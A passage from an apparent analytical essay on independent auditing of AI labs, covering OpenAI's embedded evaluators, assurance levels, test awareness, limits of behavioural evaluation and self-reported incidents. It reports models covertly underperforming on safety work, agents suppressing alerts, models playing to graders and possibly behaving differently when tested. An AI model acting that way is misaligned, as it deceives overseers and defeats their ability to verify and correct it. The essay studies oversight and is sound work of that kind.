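OpenAI covers the computing costs but does not pay Transluce, and it must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which is the most damaging restriction because outsiders have no other way to test claims about those models. It will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above the company's managers will see them.

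Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can reveal the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also weakens the kind of insider disclosure that exposed Theranos, because a request for confirmation could show managers which employee had talked.

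METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist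 for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on its approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme does not fulfil the promise, but he welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and he considers the four assessors good choices.

### What an audit can rule out

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

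At AAL-1, the highest level then in practice, auditors assess a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can catch a badly designed test or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, but they can't rule out that the company withheld a worse result. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They could notice many honest mistakes, and many cases where a company's practice differs from its policy. At AAL-3, auditors would take even less for granted, though a company might still deceive them about something important. They could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions only at AAL-4.

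Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems close to AAL-2, while Transluce's six-week pilot is closer to AAL-1. Neither would reliably detect deliberate deception, such as Theranos hiding a room from a state inspector.

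Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models in November, after the company had released newer ones.

Compulsory audits would be one answer to companies choosing their own evaluators. Goyal and colleagues mention federal legislation that would require audits of leading AI companies, but in late November it was still only a proposal. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. For now, the White House prefers the industry to police itself. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, told Axios that what the companies are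 doing is good but "only based on their goodwill".

### When a model suspects a test

Better access does not prevent a model from suspecting that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure does not measure how often the model behaved differently as a result.

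A clean result is still weaker evidence when the model mentions a test in 96% of trials. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 trials and see no misbehaviour. If they could trust every trial, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If they can trust only the 40 trials in which the model did not mention a test, the true rate could be as high as 7%. This calculation is pessimistic, because the other 960 trials probably provide some evidence. It could also be too optimistic, since a model may suspect a test without saying so.

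Volkswagen's diesel cars are a useful comparison. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had already used portable instruments to measure emissions from two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads, and found that one of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's regulator investigated further, and Volkswagen admitted the deception after officials made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models.

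Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer may sincerely believe a misleadingly good result. The remedy in both cases is to measure behaviour in ordinary use.

The West Virginia researchers could do this because they could get the cars without Volkswagen's help and drive them on public roads. An internal AI model does its ordinary work on the company's own computers, and only the company has the record of what it did there. The closest an outsider can get to a road test is therefore a search of the company's logs. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their controls during internal use, and METR will read records from training. Both depend on OpenAI to supply the right records, as if Volkswagen had chosen the route and supplied the readings.

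### Can tests show that a danger is absent?

Some researchers think that evaluators cannot settle the most important questions by watching a model's behaviour, however good their access. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control. Evaluators mostly have records of what the model did in tests, and a model that hides an objective during them produces the same record as a model without one.

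Their argument can be put in terms of odds:

odds of a hidden objective after the test = odds before the test × (chance that a model with one passes ÷ chance that a model without one passes)

If a model with a hidden objective and a model without one would both certainly pass, the fraction is 1 and the evaluator learns nothing from a pass. If the model with the hidden objective would fail half the time and the other would always pass, a pass halves the odds that the tested model has a hidden objective. The test's value depends on how well a model can hide its objective, which the evaluator does not know.

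Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability, or measure its bias. For the harder claims, they want evaluators to be able to study models' internal workings. In one study they cite, simple detectors reading a model's internal numbers caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that might not be accurate enough for routine monitoring, because if one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, about ten in every eleven alarms would be false. Goyal and colleagues found that detectors can also do much worse on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap.

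Seth and Sankarapu overstate what the law demands. California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose information about risks, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They partly anticipate this objection by distinguishing what satisfies a law from what an independent party could verify. Their argument works better against companies' own statements. When a company reports that it found no long-running deception, it is describing its search, and the report is not evidence that the search would have caught a skilled deceiver.

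The best reply is that a company does not need to know a model's hidden aims if it can show that the model cannot do serious harm, or that monitors would catch it trying. Behavioural tests can help establish both. Testers can plant known examples of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor detects, much as medical laboratories use control samples to check their tests. METR recently ran an exercise of this kind at OpenAI, and the two have provisionally agreed on another.

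This reply is persuasive for models that are worse at evading monitors than the testers are. It weakens as models improve, because planted examples show only that the monitor catches tricks the testers thought of. The agents that suppressed alerts inside OpenAI suggest that models are not far from matching the testers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) takes a sensible approach, in which a developer states its safety claims explicitly and evaluators try to verify or falsify each one. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine the claim that people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion, which is easier to test than the claim that the model has no wish to subvert anything.

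### What companies report about themselves

Companies also publish bad news before an evaluator finds it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. In September it disclosed six new incidents involving its models, according to Curi, and proposed a voluntary public reporting system for such incidents. OpenAI and Apollo also found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over what users or OpenAI's leaders have asked for.

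These reports are good evidence that OpenAI publishes some unwelcome results, but much weaker evidence about what it leaves out. All three concern the behaviour of models, which a company can present as a scientific problem that its competitors share. A finding that managers had ignored a warning, or that an earlier safety claim was false, would be more embarrassing and could help someone suing the company. OpenAI's first announcement of the Hugging Face attack left out the warnings its staff had received in May and June, although the company published them the following month.

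Outsiders can't tell what share of its bad results a company publishes, because they don't know the total. Embedded evaluators could estimate that share by looking for problems independently and then checking which of them the company had already disclosed. If they found 20 serious problems and the company had published five of them, the estimated disclosure rate would be 25%. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and it might be lower still if evaluators and the company both tend to find the obvious ones. But the public would learn more from even a rough figure than from another candid report. To calculate it for internal models, evaluators would have to be free to publish at least the number of problems they found in those models, which Transluce's agreement with OpenAI does not appear to allow.
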